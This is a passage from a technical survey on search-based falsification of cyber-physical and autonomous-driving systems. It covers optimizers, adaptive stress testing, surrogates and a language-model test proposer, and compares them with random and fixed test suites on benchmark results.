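In the third run, the throttle stays closed at the first three control points while the brake is on, and the engine reaches only 1,896 revolutions per minute. A black-box optimizer has only the numbers in this table to work with.

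Search methods differ mainly in step 1. Every method must divide its runs between exploitation (testing close to the best result so far) and exploration (testing where little is known). The time a method takes to choose a test rarely matters if the simulator is slow. One run of an industrial satellite model that Menghi and colleagues describe takes about 84 minutes, so 100 runs take almost six days.

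### How many control points to use

Each control point adds a dimension to the search, and optimizers perform poorly in many dimensions. But with too few control points, the search may not be able to produce an input that violates the requirement. For example, if a violation requires an input to switch between its extremes 20 times, a signal that holds each value until the next control point needs at least 21 control points.

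Describing the signal differently can avoid this. In *On Input Generators for Cyber-Physical Systems Falsification*, Ramezani, Donzé and colleagues (2024) describe a pulse generator that produces a square wave from up to five numbers: its period, width, delay, and high and low values. They designed it for a model of a steam condenser that no tool in an earlier comparison had falsified. The known counterexample alternated between extreme values, and the pulse generator could produce a violation by varying only the period.

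They then tried one, three and five numbers per input signal on 44 requirements, with five searches per requirement and up to 1,000 simulations per search. With one number, the pulse generator led to a violation of 33 requirements in every search with all four search methods. With more numbers, the best method was TuRBO, a form of Bayesian optimization. With three numbers, it found violations of 43 requirements and succeeded in 214 of 220 searches. With five, it found violations of all 44 but succeeded in only 209 searches, because some violations became harder to find.

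A tester who doesn't know how many numbers are needed to produce a violation can start with a few and add more. Corso and colleagues describe a method that makes this choice part of the search. An outer loop picks the number of time steps, and an inner loop searches for the lowest score over that many steps.

### Simulated annealing and evolution strategies

Simulated annealing works on one test at a time, making a random change to it and running the result. If the score is lower, the search continues from the new test. If the score is higher by $\Delta$, the search still moves to the new test with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta}$, where $\beta$ starts small and grows during the search. For example, if the current test scores 20 and the new one scores 25, the search accepts the new test 61% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$, but less than 1% of the time with $\beta = 1$. The search therefore explores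 widely at first and later moves mostly to tests with lower scores.

The random change must keep every value within its bounds. Corso and colleagues describe a scheme that picks a random direction, works out how far the test can move before any value leaves its range, and picks a random distance up to that limit. If the throttle is at 98 out of 100, a direction that raises it limits every other value to a short step too. A later version avoids this by choosing the distance separately for each value. Simulated annealing is easy to set up and can escape local minima, but it keeps almost no information beyond the current test, so it suits simulators that run quickly.

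CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws a group of tests from a normal distribution, which has a centre and a spread in each direction, and ranks them by score. The default group size for a ten-number input is ten. The algorithm then moves the centre to a weighted average of the better half and stretches the distribution in the directions that led to improvement. If the best tests all raise the throttle at both of the first two control points, later groups will mostly vary those two values together. The steps get longer when successive moves of the centre point the same way and shorter when they cancel out.

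CMA-ES suits continuous inputs that affect the score jointly, when the tester can do hundreds or thousands of runs. It is not designed for discrete choices such as the type of vehicle ahead. Genetic algorithms can handle these choices because they create new tests by combining parts of two good ones and changing some values at random. Elimelech and colleagues note that most other falsification methods assume every input is a number in a continuous range.

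### Bayesian optimization, worked by hand

When each run is expensive, it is worth spending more effort on choosing it. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the scores so far. For any untested input $x$, the model gives a predicted score $m(x)$ and a standard deviation $s(x)$, which measures the uncertainty of the prediction. A common rule is to run the test with the smallest value of

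$$m(x) - 2s(x),$$

known as the lower confidence bound. A test can have a low bound because its predicted score is low or because the prediction is very uncertain, so the rule combines exploitation with exploration.

Suppose a simulated car must stay at least 1 metre from a pedestrian. Each run's score is the smallest gap between them in metres, minus 1. The tester varies only the delay before the pedestrian steps off the kerb, in whole seconds from 0 to 10. Three initial runs, with delays of 0, 5 and 10 seconds, score 5, 4 and 7.

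The simplest Gaussian process for this purpose is the Wiener process, which Harold Kushner used in an early version of the method in 1964. Between two neighbouring tested delays $a$ and $b$ with scores $y_a$ and $y_b$, it predicts a straight line, and the uncertainty is largest in the middle:

$$m(x) = y_a + \frac{x-a}{b-a}(y_b - y_a), \qquad s(x) = 2\sqrt{\frac{(x-a)(b-x)}{b-a}}.$$

The factor 2 is the tester's assumption about how much the score typically changes from one second to the next. For a delay of 3 seconds, the neighbours are 0 and 5. The prediction is $5 - \tfrac{3}{5} = 4.4$, the standard deviation is $2\sqrt{3 \times 2/5} \approx 2.19$, and the bound is about 0.02. No other delay has a lower bound, so this is the next run. The search continues as follows:

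| Iteration | Delay chosen | Prediction | Standard deviation | Bound | Next-lowest bound | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.4 | 2.19 | 0.02 | 0.22 (delay 2) | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.63 | −0.27 | 0.17 (delay 4) | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.0 | 1.41 | 0.17 | 0.82 (delay 7) | 3.5 |
| 4 | 7 | 5.2 | 2.19 | 0.82 | 1.02 (delay 6) | −0.5 |

The first iteration finds a low score at 3 seconds, and the next two test either side of it. Both scores are higher, so little uncertainty remains near 3 seconds. The fourth iteration moves to the wide gap between 5 and 10 seconds, although the predicted score there is well above the best result so far. It finds a violation in which the car passes within half a metre of the pedestrian.

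The violating score is 2.6 standard deviations below its prediction, which suggests that the tester assumed too little variation. With a factor of 1 instead of 2, the fourth run would have used a delay of 6 seconds. Elimelech and colleagues warn that users often choose such assumptions because they make the computation easy, and that poor assumptions can slow the search.

Most falsifiers use smoother Gaussian processes that work in several dimensions. The tester chooses a function $k(x,x')$ that describes how closely the scores of two inputs should be related. If $y$ is the list of scores, measured from their expected average, then

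$$m(x) = k_x^{\top}K^{-1}y, \qquad s(x)^2 = k(x,x) - k_x^{\top}K^{-1}k_x,$$

where $K$ contains the value of $k$ for every pair of tested inputs and $k_x$ contains its value for $x$ and each tested input. The time needed to invert $K$ grows with the cube of the number of runs. The method therefore suits slow simulators, few dimensions and at most a few thousand runs. It can also allow for chance, when the same test gives a different score each time.

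A requirement made of several parts can produce a score that a single smooth model fits badly. *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) gives an example with one input and two parts joined by "and". One part's score changes slowly, while the other's is flat apart from two narrow dips that cause the violations. When the search modeled the combined score with a single Gaussian process, it used many runs in a region with no violation. When it modeled each part with a separate Gaussian process, it found a violation after about 17 runs on average.

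### Building a test one step at a time

Tree search builds the input in pieces, unlike the methods so far, which choose the whole input before the run begins. Each branch of the tree is a sequence of disturbances, such as gusts of wind or a pedestrian's steps, and the search can extend a promising branch without starting over.

Monte Carlo tree search repeats four steps. It follows existing branches from the start of the run, adds a new disturbance at the end, completes the run with random disturbances, and uses the result to update the average reward of every branch it followed. To choose between branches, it uses a formula that Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give as

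$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}},$$

where $Q$ is the branch's estimated reward, $n$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N$ is the number of visits to the point where the branches divide, and $c$ sets the amount of exploration. Suppose $c = 1$ and $N = 20$. A branch with reward 0.6 after 16 tries scores 1.03, and one with reward 0.4 after four tries scores 1.27, so the search tries the second again.

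Las Vegas tree search, another method in Corso and colleagues' survey, favours long disturbances with extreme values at first and tries shorter, milder ones later. It abandons a branch as soon as a lower bound on the score shows that no continuation can violate the requirement.

Tree search suits failures that build up over many steps, but it needs a simulator that can resume from a saved state or replay a run exactly. Elimelech and colleagues add that such methods check the requirement each time a run is extended, so they suit rules that hold until something breaks them. They are less suited to tasks in which every partial run counts as unfinished.

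Reinforcement learning trains a program, usually a neural network, to choose each disturbance based on the current situation. Training rewards choices that bring the agent closer to a failure, which makes those choices more likely. Because the program can react to what the agent does, it works for long runs and for simulators with their own randomness. Corso and colleagues caution that this method may need many simulations and that the training can be fragile. The method is more worthwhile when the tester wants failures from many starting conditions, because one trained program can work for all of them.

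### Adaptive stress testing

A search that only minimizes robustness may return a counterexample that would almost never happen. Lee and colleagues point out that a collision is almost always possible in traffic, because an oncoming car could swerve into the agent's lane at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. If $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state of the simulation and $E$ is the set of failure states, the objective is

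$$\max_{x_0,\ldots,x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E.$$

The tester must supply $p$, the probability of each disturbance. Suppose a collision can happen in two ways over five steps. In one, the pedestrian makes five slightly unusual moves, each with probability 0.1, for a joint probability of $10^{-5}$. In the other, three moves have probability 0.5 and two have probability 0.001, for a joint probability of $1.25 \times 10^{-7}$. The first is 80 times as likely, so adaptive stress testing ranks it higher.

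To find such a sequence by reinforcement learning or tree search, Lee and colleagues turn the objective into a reward for each step:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \ln p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the miss distance, or how close the run came to a failure. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely failure has the highest total reward of all failures. The simulator can remain a black box. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the simulator only has to return the likelihood of each disturbance and whether a failure has occurred.

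The size of $R_E$ determines whether a collision gets a higher reward than a miss. In the example, the more likely collision has a reward of $5\ln 0.1 + R_E \approx -11.5 + R_E$. A run of five ordinary moves, each with probability 0.5, that misses the pedestrian by 5 metres has a reward of about $-3.5 - 5 = -8.5$. The learner therefore does better by avoiding the collision if $R_E$ is 0, and much better by causing it if $R_E$ is 100.

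A large $R_E$ helps only after the learner has reached a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) notes that without a miss distance, the reward for likely moves can teach the learner to make only ordinary ones, so it may never find a failure. The paper uses go-explore, which runs a tree search and then trains a neural network on what it finds. In a simulated pedestrian crossing, go-explore found failures in scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods could not solve, without using the distance between car and pedestrian.

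Lee and colleagues used tree search to test prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. They introduced a differential version of the search, which runs two systems side by side and rewards failures that occur in only one, and used it to compare ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS. The differential version has some of the advantage of a fixed suite, because both systems face the same test. For self-driving cars, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that deep reinforcement learning reached more probable failures than tree search did, with less computation.

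Likely failures are not always useful. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) observed in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the method tends to find collisions that no driver could have avoided, and often the same type repeatedly. When they added knowledge about driving to the reward, the search found a wider range of failures.

### Searching a cheap copy of the system

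Bayesian optimization models only the score. Another approach is to fit a surrogate that imitates the system's whole output, and then search the surrogate. Menghi and colleagues' tool, ARIsTEO, fits a surrogate to a few runs of the real model, runs an ordinary falsifier on the surrogate until it finds a violation, and then tries that test on the real model. If the real model also violates the requirement, the search ends. If not, the surrogate was wrong about that test, so ARIsTEO refits it with the new run included and searches again.

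The search may run the surrogate thousands of times for each run of the real model. On five public models, ARIsTEO found 24% more violations than S-TaLiRo, a widely used falsifier that searches the real model directly, and found them in 31% less time. On an industrial satellite model, ARIsTEO found violations of all three requirements, averaging about four hours per requirement, while S-TaLiRo found none in four hours.

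The choice of surrogate can also make the search easier. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes how the tool FReaK fits a linear model to a nonlinear system by using functions of the system's variables, such as their squares, as extra variables. Because the model is linear, the tool can calculate which states the model can reach and express the requirement as a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. Solving it gives the input with the lowest score in the surrogate, which the tool can then try on the real system.

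Surrogate refinement suits slow simulators whose behaviour a simple model can approximate. One surrogate can also serve several requirements. The method works less well when a small change in input causes a sudden change in behaviour, because the surrogate may smooth over the region that contains the failure.

### A language model as the proposer

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give a language model the requirement and the names, times and ranges of all ten inputs, so it can propose full throttle and no brake before any simulation has run. Numerical methods treat the throttle and the brake as interchangeable variables, so they have no basis for choosing their first test.

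After each run, the program adds the result to the prompt, which keeps the ten most recent runs in order. Each entry contains the ten input values, the score, the output at each control point, and the moment that decided the score. For nested formulas, the program traces this moment to the innermost part of the formula. One example requires that, at every moment in the first 10 seconds, a signal is zero or more at some point between 1 and 3 seconds later. The outer operator has its lowest score at second 2, but that score comes from the signal's value at second 3. The prompt gives second 3, because lowering the signal there lowers the score.

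This approach works well when the system's inputs have familiar names and fairly predictable effects, and when the simulator is slow enough that calling a language model adds little to the total time. Names help less if the violation depends on finely tuned numbers. The language model's only explicit rule for exploration is an instruction to propose a point different from those in the prompt.

### When the search settles in the wrong place

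Hill climbing would have failed in the pedestrian example. It tries the neighbours of the best test so far and moves only if one scores lower. From a delay of 3 seconds, which scores 2, it would try delays of 2 and 4 seconds, find higher scores at both, and stop without finding the violation at 7 seconds. The 3-second delay is a local minimum, and searches most often fail by getting stuck in one.

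More sophisticated methods have the same problem. In *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals*, Ernst and Fejlek (2024) started CMA-ES from 50 random inputs to search for violations of a requirement on the transmission's engine speed. After 2,500 simulations per search, only 12 of the 50 had found a violation. They then added a speed condition to the requirement with "and". The same counterexample still violated the combined requirement, but the extra condition changed the scores, and none of the 50 searches succeeded. On a requirement that involved the gear, CMA-ES nearly always stopped immediately because neighbouring inputs had the same score.

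The simplest remedy is to restart from a new random input. If each search succeeds with probability 12/50, or 24%, then 11 independent searches have a 95% chance of at least one success. That could take up to 27,500 simulations. Restarts are less promising for the second requirement, where all 50 searches failed and the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 6%.

Restarts can also use results from earlier searches. Corso and colleagues describe SOAR, which fits one Gaussian process to the whole test space and others to small regions. The global model helps choose a region, and a local one guides the search within it until the scores stop improving. Another option is to combine a method that explores with one that exploits. In one hybrid, tree search picks a region of the test space and an ordinary optimizer searches within it. CMA-ES gained less from this than simulated annealing did,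 because CMA-ES already has its own exploration strategy. Some tree-based methods instead enforce diversity by rejecting any new state too similar to one already in the tree.

Different inputs may lead to the same behaviour, so some methods explore outputs instead. A rapidly exploring random tree, a method from robot motion planning, picks a random target among the possible outputs, finds the output it has already reached that is closest to the target, and extends the run from there. An isolated output is closest to more targets, so the search extends from it more often. For example, if the search has reached the values 1, 2, 3 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, the value 9 is closest to 40% of random targets and the value 2 to only 10%.

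Ernst and Fejlek show why this may not be enough. Suppose a signal starts at 0 and can rise or fall by at most 1 per second for 30 seconds, and the requirement is that if it ever exceeds 6, it never falls to −6 or below. A run that violates this must both exceed 6 and fall to −6 or below. The tree soon contains some runs that go up and others that go down. To violate the requirement, a run that has gone up must come back down through values the tree already covers, where the method rarely extends runs.

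Their own algorithm therefore explores whole output signals. It keeps a library of complete runs. To add a new one, it picks a random target feature for the output, finds the run in the library that comes closest to it, and makes a random change to that run's input. The algorithm doesn't use robustness, so flat regions in the score don't affect it, and testers can check many requirements against the same library. They can also use the library's runs as starting points for an optimizer. But without a score to guide the search, many runs may produce outputs irrelevant to the requirement.

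### What convergence results promise

Some search methods are proven to converge. Lee and colleagues cite a proof that their form of tree search approaches the best possible solution as the number of iterations goes to infinity. Simulated annealing has a similar guarantee if $\beta$ grows slowly enough, but the schedule in the proof is too slow for most practical budgets. According to Corso and colleagues, evolutionary algorithms generally have no convergence guarantee.

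These convergence results matter less in practice than they may seem. Uniform random testing also eventually finds any failure region of nonzero volume, so convergence alone is no reason to prefer a search. Testers also can't use a convergence proof of this kind to determine how many runs are enough. After any finite number of runs on a continuous test space, a black-box system could still fail at an untested point.

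A finite number of runs can guarantee that no violation exists only under an assumption about the system. Suppose the tester in the pedestrian example knows that the score cannot change by more than 3 per second of delay. A run with a score of 4 then rules out violations at delays within 4/3 seconds of the one tested. After the first three iterations, the six runs rule out every delay from 0 to 10 seconds except those between about 6.3 and 7.7. A score above 2 at 7 seconds would have ruled out those as well and proved that no delay in the range causes a violation.

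For most agents, nobody knows such a limit, and a car that brakes for one pedestrian and not for another may not have one. Even with a known limit, covering a ten-dimensional test space in this way can take billions of runs. Part-X, covered later with the estimation of failure rates, gives statistical guarantees instead. Any guarantee applies only to the inputs that the tester's parameterization can produce. If the steam condenser's input had been restricted to a constant value, even an unlimited search could not have found the counterexample that switches back and forth.

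## How search compares with random and fixed tests on simulated systems

Whether guided search beats random testing depends mainly on how much of the test space violates the requirement. It also depends on the goal, because the methods that find one counterexample fastest are often poor at finding all the regions where failures occur. Most of the evidence comes from small simulated systems that researchers have shared for years.

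### Ten trials per requirement

The broadest comparison is an annual competition between falsification programs. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives results for eight programs on systems including the automatic transmission, a line of five cars following one another, and a pacemaker. Each program had ten trials per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per trial. The baseline was uniform random testing, which draws every input value evenly from its range.

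Four of the requirements show how widely the results vary:

- AT1 is the transmission requirement used above, that the speed stays below 120 for the first 20 seconds.
- CC4 concerns the gap between the last two of the five cars. At every moment in the first 65 seconds, a five-second stretch with a gap of at least 8 must begin within the next 30 seconds.
- AT2 requires the engine to stay below 4,750 revolutions per minute for ten seconds.
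- AT53 requires the car to stay in third gear for at least 2.5 seconds whenever it shifts into it.

The table covers the version of the competition in which every program must use the same input format. It shows how many of ten trials succeeded, with the average number of simulations in the successful trials in brackets. ARIsTEO searches a surrogate, ATheNA adds a hand-written score to the robustness, CRLFal uses reinforcement learning, and ForeSee scores one part of the requirement at a time.

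| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | CRLFal | ForeSee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (30.7) | 8 (472.6) |
| CC4 | 0 | 0 | 1 (557) | 8 (43.6) | 8 (522.8) |
| AT2 | 10 (18.8) | 10 (22.2) | 10 (83.4) | 10 (20.7) | 7 (52.4) |
| AT53 | 10 (1.5) | 10 (1.7) | 10 (13.1) | 10 (13) | 10 (1.3) |

On AT1 and CC4, random testing never succeeded, while some guided programs nearly always did. On AT2 and AT53, random testing did as well as or better than most of the guided programs.

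The random baseline also indicates how large each failure region is. If a share $v$ of the test space violates the requirement, random testing needs $1/v$ simulations on average to find a violation. An average of 18.8 therefore suggests that about 5% of the test space violates AT2, and an average of 1.5 suggests that about two thirds violates AT53. On AT1, ten trials of 1,500 simulations produced no violation, so by the rule of three the failure region is probably smaller than 3/15,000, or 0.02% of the test space. The same limit applies to CC4. Random testing would need at least 5,000 simulations on average to hit a region that small. (The competition also publishes direct estimates of region size from Part-X, which do not always agree with these figures.)

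Guided search has little chance to help when the region of failing inputs is large. One of the competing programs, a form of Bayesian optimization called ConBO-LS, samples 100 points before it starts to optimize. It found a violation of AT2 after 13.7 simulations on average, so it typically finished before any optimization began.

The size of a failure region depends on the input format as well as on the vehicle. In another version of the competition, participants could choose how the pedal positions varied between control points, and random testing found a violation of the first-gear counterpart of AT53 in only one trial of ten. With the common format, in which the pedals jump from one position to the next, it found one in all ten trials, after about 20 simulations. The effect was reversed for second gear, where the common format raised the average from 4 simulations to 74.

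Guidance can also make a search less effective than random testing. Under requirement AT6b, if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the speed must stay below 50 for the first eight seconds. With the common format, random testing found a violation in every trial, after 472 simulations on average, while ARIsTEO found a violation in only four of ten trials. Its surrogate may have been inaccurate in the part of the test space that contains the violations.

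### A language model that proposes the tests

In September 2026, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues published results for LLM-Falsifier, their program that uses a language model to generate each new test. They ran it on 21 of the competition's requirements, ten times each, and compared it with the programs that entered in 2025. It ranked first on 14, including two ties. On six requirements, every run found a violation in its first simulation.

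The results vary widely between requirements. In the table below, the best 2025 program is always FReaK, the surrogate-based tool described above. CCx concerns the gaps between all five cars, and NN concerns how quickly a magnet settles after its controller receives a new target position. AT51 and AT54 are the first-gear and fourth-gear versions of AT53.

| Requirement | LLM-Falsifier | FReaK | Random |
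|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 10 (1.0) | 10 (4.8) | 0 |
| AT6b | 10 (4.7) | 10 (6.2) | 10 (251.3) |
| CCx | 10 (9.0) | 10 (110.5) | 7 (338.1) |
| CC4 | 5 (58.6) | 10 (176.7) | 0 |
| NN | 1 (97.0) | 10 (2.0) | 10 (38.6) |
| AT51 | 0 | 10 (8.7) | 1 (923.0) |
| AT54 | 0 | 10 (2.4) | 3 (932.0) |

To save money, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues stopped each run after 100 simulations instead of 1,500, so LLM-Falsifier might have succeeded more often with the full budget. But the lower cap does not explain the result on NN. Random testing needs an average of 38.6 simulations to find a violation there, so it would find one within 100 about 93% of the time.

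LLM-Falsifier failed completely on two of the four gear requirements, AT51 and AT54. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute this to the gear number, which changes in whole steps and leaves the robustness stuck at values such as 0.5. But the requirements for second and third gear have the same kind of score, and LLM-Falsifier violated both in every run, after 1.3 and 2.3 simulations on average. Those are also the two that random testing violates easily, after 4 and 19 simulations. When the score provides no direction, the search amounts to guessing, which works only if the failure region is large. FReaK did well on all four because it models the system's behaviour and does not rely on the score alone.

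Random testing also easily violates three of the six requirements that LLM-Falsifier violated on its first attempt, needing between 8 and 15 simulations on average. For these three, the language model may take more time than it saves. With the model used for the main results, an iteration on the transmission took about 82 seconds. On AT2, random testing needs 6.6 more simulations than LLM-Falsifier, so it would finish sooner if a simulation takes less than about 12 seconds.

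### What the signal names contribute

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also measured how much each kind of information in the prompt helps. They started with a prompt that listed the inputs by number and gave only the scores of earlier tests, then added information in three steps. These runs used a smaller language model, GPT-5-nano. The table shows three requirements. One of them, CC5, is another rule about the gaps between the five cars.

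| Information in the prompt | AT1 | AT6b | CC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input numbers, ranges and scores | 9 (25.2) | 5 (60.2) | 10 (12.0) |
| Adding the requirement and the signal names | 10 (1.4) | 9 (50.7) | 5 (59.0) |
| Adding output values during the run | 10 (1.4) | 10 (14.2) | 4 (49.5) |
| Adding the moment that decided the score | 10 (1.2) | 10 (9.3) | 7 (29.0) |

On AT1, nearly all the improvement came from the names and the requirement. Another model's written reasoning for this requirement was that exceeding 120 needs a high throttle and a low brake. On AT6b, where the car has to gain speed while the engine turns slowly, the output values helped more. On CC5, the extra information made the search worse.

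The experiment added the names and the requirement together, so it cannot show how much the names contribute alone. It also doesn't show why they help. The transmission benchmark and many papers about it have been public for more than a decade, and a prompt that mentions a throttle from 0 to 100 and a brake from 0 to 325 could lead a language model to reproduce solutions from its training data. The model could probably find full throttle without having seen it there, but not every requirement has such an obvious solution. Running the search on a new system with equally informative names would show whether the names still help when there are no published solutions to reproduce.

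A second program of this kind, GLLMPro, entered the 2026 competition with a larger model, GPT-5, and its results were similarly mixed. It found violations of AT1 and AT2 with its first simulation in all ten trials. On CC5 it found a violation in only seven trials, after 251 simulations on average, while random testing found one in all ten after an average of 37.

### One failure or all of them

All these results measure how quickly a program finds its first violation. A developer who wants to repair the agent may need to know every kind of situation in which it fails, and a search that keeps returning to the same kind of situation is much less useful for that.

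*Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* (Sorokin, Safin and Nejati, 2024) measured this on an industrial driverless parking system. In the simulator, a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle and crosses the car's path. The tester sets the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian starts walking. A run fails if the car passes too close to the pedestrian while moving too fast.

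To learn where the failures were, Sorokin and colleagues first ran a grid of 25 values for each setting, which took 15,625 simulations. Under the broadest of three definitions of failure, 558 of them (3.6%) failed. They then ran each method ten times, with 2,000 tests per run. For every failing point on the grid, they measured the distance to the nearest failure the method had found. A low average distance means the method's failures are spread over the whole failure region.

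They compared random testing with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that optimizes several scores at once, here the distance to the pedestrian and the car's speed. They also tried a version of NSGA-II that rewards tests unlike earlier ones, and OMOPSO, which moves a swarm of tests towards the best results so far. For the broadest definition, the results were:

| Method | Iterations to first failure | Failures found in one run | Average distance |
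|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5 | 89 | 0.073 |
| NSGA-II | 1.5 | 429 | 0.231 |
| NSGA-II with diversity | 1.1 | 137 | 0.153 |
| OMOPSO | 1.8 | 57 | 0.106 |

NSGA-II found almost five times as many failures as random testing and found its first failure sooner. However, its 429 failures lay close together, and it had the worst coverage of the four methods. Part of its early lead may not come from search, because its first 40 tests were a Latin hypercube sample.

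Sorokin and colleagues explain the clustering geometrically. An algorithm like NSGA-II favours tests that no other test beats on every score. With two scores, the best possible results form at most a curve, while the failures fill an area. The better the algorithm optimizes, the more of its tests lie along the curve, leaving the rest of the area untested. A search that minimizes a single robustness score also tends to cluster its tests, because it moves toward the lowest point.

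Sorokin and colleagues repeated the comparison on a program that recognizes handwritten digits. Across both systems and all three definitions of failure, random testing had significantly better coverage than NSGA-II or OMOPSO in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the twelfth showed no significant difference. Rewarding diversity closed about half of the gap between NSGA-II and random testing on average, but never put NSGA-II ahead. They had tuned the search algorithms beforehand, so poor settings probably don't explain the results.

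The advantage of random testing depends on the size of the failure region. Under the strictest definition, only 0.4% of the parking simulations failed. Random testing found ten failures in one run, while NSGA-II found 111, and random testing's lead in coverage was no longer statistically significant. If the region were as small as the one for AT1, the expected number of failures in 2,000 random tests would be less than one, and the tests would cover none of the region.

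### Covering states instead of failures

Another approach is to ignore the requirement and try to visit as many different states of the system as possible. To do this, the program in *Coverage Explorer* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) learns a linear surrogate from past runs, picks a target state in a region those runs have not reached, and uses the surrogate to calculate inputs that steer the system there.

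They measure coverage with a score that gives less credit to a state close to one already visited. On a scale from 0 to 100, visiting the states 20 and 60 scores 2. Adding 25 raises the score only to about 2.6, because 25 is close to 20. They gave their program, random testing and a falsifier the same number of tests on three systems, and report these average scores over ten repetitions:

| System | Coverage Explorer | Random | S-TaLiRo or its Python version |
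|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car | 2,450 | 300 | 10 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5,500 | 2,300 | 64 |
| Automatic transmission | 490 | 190 | 360 |

We can learn little about falsification from the falsifier's very low scores on the car and the aircraft. The car's requirement was that neither coordinate is ever zero, but the car starts at the origin, so every run violates the requirement immediately and the falsifier has nothing to search for. The aircraft's requirement has the same flaw if the aircraft also starts at the origin, as it usually does in this benchmark.

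Only the transmission had a realistic requirement, about how long the car stays in fourth gear. On that system, the falsifier scored almost twice as high as random testing, and Coverage Explorer scored about a third higher than the falsifier. Coverage Explorer had an advantage because it chose its targets with the same score that Sheikhi and Bak used to judge the results. They did not count violations, so their experiment does not show whether visiting more states reveals more failures.

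### Mapping where a driving agent fails

A third goal is to divide the whole test space into situations where the agent passes, situations where it fails, and situations where the result is still uncertain. GUARD, a program that Tu, Suo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe, fits a Gaussian process to the results so far. It chooses tests where the predicted score is close to the limit between passing and failing, or where the prediction is very uncertain. If $m(x)$ and $s(x)$ are the prediction and its standard deviation and $\gamma$ is the limit, the next test is the one that maximizes

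$$0.5\,s(x) - |m(x) - \gamma|.$$

A falsifier would go on looking for lower scores after crossing the limit, but GUARD stays near it.

Tu and colleagues tested a driving agent in ten scenarios, such as a car cutting in from the shoulder or several cars merging at once. Each scenario had five adjustable settings, and a run failed if the vehicle came within 1 metre of another. Of these experiments, only theirs included fixed suites, which were a grid, a pairwise covering array and a covering array of strength three. They gave each method 1,000 tests per scenario.

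| Method | Share of the failure region identified | Share of predicted passes that were failures |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD | 58.9% | 5.9% |
| Grid | 25.0% | 18.9% |
| Pairwise array | 24.3% | 18.2% |
| Strength-three array | 22.5% | 20.9% |

GUARD did much better than the fixed suites, though it still missed about 40% of the failure region. Its advantage grew with the number of settings varied. When Tu and colleagues varied only one or two settings and held the others constant, a grid did well because it could test many levels of each varied setting.

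However, these figures compare predictions about untested situations, not the failures that the tests found. Tu and colleagues made the predictions for the fixed suites by assuming that all situations in the same grid cell, or with the same pair or triple of levels, have the same result. GUARD's Gaussian process makes much finer predictions. A fairer comparison would fit the same Gaussian process to the suites' results, which Tu and colleagues did not do.

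With the same Gaussian process as GUARD, three rules that falsifiers use to seek low scores, including the lower confidence bound from the pedestrian example, identified between 49% and 52% of the failure region, compared with 59% for GUARD's rule. Changing the rule for choosing tests therefore changed the result by only 7 to 10 percentage points, so much of GUARD's 34-point lead over the grid may come from how it fills in the gaps between tests.

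Two other features of the experiment favoured GUARD. An array of strength three with 12 levels per setting needs at least $12^3 = 1{,}728$ tests, so 1,000 tests cannot have covered every three-way combination of levels. To save time, Tu and colleagues also interpolated between simulator results on a fine grid instead of running the simulator for every test. Interpolation makes the boundary between passing and failing smoother, which suits a Gaussian process.

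Unlike a list of counterexamples, a map of this kind makes it possible to compare agents. Tu and colleagues made a more aggressive version of the driving agent. GUARD's estimate of the share of the test space in which the agent fails rose from 18.5% to 24.0%, and comparing the two maps showed where the original passed and the new version failed. In one such situation, the aggressive version changed lanes into merging traffic and collided.

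### Counting the failed trials

In the competition's tables, the average number of simulations covers only the successful trials. A program that succeeds rarely but quickly can then look better than one that always succeeds. A tester whose search fails has to start again, and those simulations cost as much as any others. If a program succeeds in a share $r$ of its trials, uses $\bar S$ simulations on average when it does, and stops at $B$ simulations when it does not, the average number of simulations per counterexample is

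$$\bar S + \frac{1-r}{r}\,B.$$

For CC4, this gives:

| Program | Successful trials | Average when successful | Limit per trial | Simulations per counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRLFal | 8 | 43.6 | 100 | 69 |
| LLM-Falsifier | 5 | 58.6 | 100 | 159 |
| FReaK | 10 | 176.7 | 1,500 | 177 |
| ForeSee | 8 | 522.8 | 1,500 | 898 |
| ATheNA | 2 | 618.0 | 1,500 | 6,618 |

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ranked programs first by success rate, which put LLM-Falsifier third on this requirement. It needed slightly fewer simulations per counterexample than FReaK, but the programs did not all use the same input format, and ten trials are too few to settle such a small difference. Even a program that succeeds in all ten could have a true success rate as low as 74%.

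At least one published average includes failed trials. An entry for CC4 in the 2026 tables lists one successful trial, with a mean of 1,387.3 simulations and a median of 1,500. One success after 373 simulations and nine failures at the limit of 1,500 would give exactly those figures.

### Tuning on known benchmarks

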